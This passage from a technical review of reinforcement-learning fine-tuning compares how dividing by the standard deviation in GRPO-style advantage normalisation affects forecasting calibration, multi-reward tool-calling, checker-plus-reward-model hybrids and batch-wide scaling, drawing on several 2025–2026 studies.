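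Division can distort learning even when the grader makes no mistakes. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search news articles and give probabilities for future events. The reward was a *proper scoring rule*, a formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true probability. One such rule is the negative Brier score. For a yes-or-no event and a reported probability $p$, it equals $-2(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $-2p^2$ if it doesn't.

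Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and two rollouts report 65% and 75%. If it happens, the higher forecast scores 0.12 more. If it doesn't, the lower forecast scores 0.28 more. The expected gains balance exactly:

$$0.7 \times 0.12 = 0.3 \times 0.28 = 0.084$$

The less likely outcome produces a larger gap between the forecasts' scores, which makes up for its rarity, so on average the policy stays centred on 70%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the score gap the same for both outcomes. The higher forecast is then reinforced 70% of the time and penalised by the same amount only 30% of the time, so the policy drifts towards overconfidence.

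Ye and colleagues prove a general version for events with several possible outcomes. Let $q_k$ be the probability of outcome $k$ given the evidence the model has read, and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of the rollouts' scores if outcome $k$ occurs. With very large groups, division makes the update aim for

$$\tilde q_k \propto \frac{q_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. The target is correct only if all the $\sigma_k$ are equal. In the example, with forecasts tightly clustered around 70%, $\sigma$ is 7/3 times as large for "no" as for "yes", and the target becomes about 84%. As the forecasts approach 84%, the target moves further towards certainty. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

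To test this, they trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, with and without the division. They did this for two rewards, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is also a proper scoring rule. With either reward, division made both scores on held-out events progressively worse, and the final differences were statistically significant. The model's most likely outcome was still right about as often. Most of the worsening was in reliability, which measures whether events forecast at 70%, for example, happen about 70% of the time. The forecasts had become too extreme. The confidence intervals cover variation between events but not between training runs.

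Noise can't explain this result, because the scoring formula was exact and every rollout in a group was scored against the same outcome. The harm came from discarding the size of the score gaps, which a proper scoring rule depends on. A developer who trains on graded rewards should therefore check whether the size of the gaps carries information, even if the grader is accurate.

### Several rewards at once

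Dividing by the standard deviation can also help the policy learn from small but informative reward gaps. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied training on the sum of several programmed rewards. If two rollouts have total rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages for totals of 0 and 2, although the second rollout then satisfied two requirements instead of one.

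GDPO normalises each reward separately, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation, and then adds the results. The better rollout gets +0.71 for satisfying one requirement and +1.41 for satisfying two. A final step normalises over the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't enlarge the updates. Without that step, some runs failed to converge.

The test of removing the division used a tool-calling task, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had to call the right functions with the right arguments. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and a format reward of 0 or 1 checked the structure of the response. Each method had five training runs of 100 steps.

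| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

An average of 0% means that the policy failed to learn the format in all five runs. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to instability. A more specific explanation is the difference in scale between the two rewards. In a group of four equally correct responses, two of which have the right format, the advantages are ±0.5 without division by the standard deviation. In a group split evenly between the lowest and highest correctness scores, they are ±3. GRPO's division makes them ±0.87 in both groups, which preserves the influence of the format reward in groups where nothing else differs. The lack of division may explain why the policy neglected the format, but not why it ended below the untrained model's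 4.7%.

A gap of 1 in the format reward was small compared with the range of the correctness reward, but it was always accurate, so the division kept a useful signal from being lost. In the chat experiments, the same division probably amplified noise, because the smallest gaps in a reward model's scores are often the least reliable.

GDPO also did better than GRPO when maths policies had to answer correctly in under 4,000 tokens. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and fewer of its responses broke the length limit. The untrained model had scored 29.8%, so GDPO kept most of its accuracy but did not improve it. All three models in this experiment scored lower on AIME after training with either method, probably because of the length limit. Before training, 71 to 92% of their AIME responses had exceeded it.

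In another experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues changed the reward itself, giving the length reward only to correct answers. This raised the AIME accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-7B from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO, but also led to more long responses. The model gained about as much accuracy from this change as from separate normalisation.

Separate normalisation could amplify noise if one of the rewards came from a reward model. Suppose four responses in a group of eight are correct, and a reward model adds scores that differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the program adds the rewards before normalising them, the noise contributes about 0.04 to a typical advantage, compared with 0.94 from correctness. If it normalises them separately, the noise contributes about 1, roughly as much as correctness does. Liu, Dong and colleagues used only programmed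 rewards, so they didn't test this case.

### Keeping reward-model scores within a checker's verdict

A safer way to combine the two signals is to rank responses first by the checker's verdict and use the reward model only to rank those with the same verdict. HERO, which Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, does this by rescaling the reward model's scores separately for accepted and rejected responses, so that each set fills a narrow band around the checker's reward.

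With bands 0.2 wide, for example, HERO gives rejected responses rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, and accepted ones rewards between 0.9 and 1.1. A rejected response can't outscore an accepted one, however high the reward model scores it. When the checker rejects a whole group, binary rewards would give no update, but the reward model's scores still rank the responses. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which these scores vary more.

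In maths experiments, HERO outperformed training on the checker alone and on the reward model alone, including on problems whose answers are hard to verify by rule. HERO's reward differs from both in the information it contains as well as its scaling, so these comparisons don't show how much the bands contributed.

The bands limit the reward model's influence only where the checker distinguishes between responses. Rescaling stretches the scores in each band to its full width, even if they were originally almost equal. If the checker rejects every response in a group, later dividing by the group's standard deviation would also cancel the band's width, so a narrow band would give no protection. The bands also preserve the checker's mistakes, since a correct response that it rejects still scores below every accepted one.

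### Batch-wide normalisation

Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *REINFORCE++* for normalising by the standard deviation of the whole batch rather than of each group. A group's standard deviation is calculated from only a few rewards, including the one being normalised, so the resulting advantage is a biased estimate. With the batch's standard deviation, the bias shrinks as the batch grows.

For binary rewards, this bias isn't necessarily harmful, since the group's divisor affects only a prompt's weight. In Ge and colleagues' tests of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, batch scaling scored 1.1 to 2.6 points below group scaling and 1.0 to 1.6 points above no division. The latter gap is too small to distinguish clearly from chance with three seeds. A small gap is expected because, within a batch, batch scaling and no division differ only by a common factor, which Adam largely cancels.

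The case for batch scaling is stronger with learned scores, but it rests on an algebraic argument about noise. Ge and colleagues compared the three options only on binary rewards, and the chat experiments compared group scaling with no division but did not test batch scaling.

### Direct comparisons and combined evidence

The table lists the trials that changed the division or the way of normalising several rewards. "Group" means division by the group's standard deviation.

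| Reward | Choice tested | Result | Seeds per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, chat, 8B policy | None instead of group | Win rate up 3.8 points | 1 |
| Binary, maths, 4B policy | None instead of group | Accuracy up 0.1 points | Not stated |
| Binary, maths, 1.5B policy | Group instead of none | Accuracy up 2.1 to 4.2 points | 3 |
| Binary, maths, 7B policy, mostly solved problems | Group instead of none | No clear difference | 3 |
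| Binary, maths, 7B policy, harder problems | Group instead of none | Accuracy up about 6 points | 1 |
| Rubric, judge and programmed checks, 7B policy | Fixed factor instead of group | Faster improvement, higher peak | 1 |
| Proper scoring rules, 106B policy | None instead of group | Better probabilities, similar accuracy | Not stated |
| Correctness and format, 1.5B policy | None instead of group | Correct format down from 76.3% to 0% | 5 |
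| Correctness and format, 1.5B policy | Separate normalisation instead of group | Correct format up 4.3 points | 5 |

The chat runs directly support the advice to drop the division for reward-model scores. The claim that the type of reward determines whether division helps, however, depends on comparing those runs with maths runs that used a different policy and different training settings. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports both tests, so they at least come from the same research group. A stronger test would train the same policy on the same maths problems with a checker and with a reward model, each with and without the division.

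Results from the smaller model in Ge and colleagues' experiments support the advice to keep the division for binary rewards, but the 4-billion-parameter maths runs and the three-seed test at 7 billion parameters do not. These trials don't show that model size caused the difference, because the problems and the starting accuracy also changed.

Recommendations to use batch scaling for learned scores, or to normalise a reward model separately from a checker, are based on evidence from programmed rewards and the theory of noise. The forecasting and tool-calling trials also show that whether a reward is binary or learned is too coarse a rule for choosing a normalisation. Both trials used programmed rewards, but removing the division improved the forecasts and ruined the format of the tool calls.
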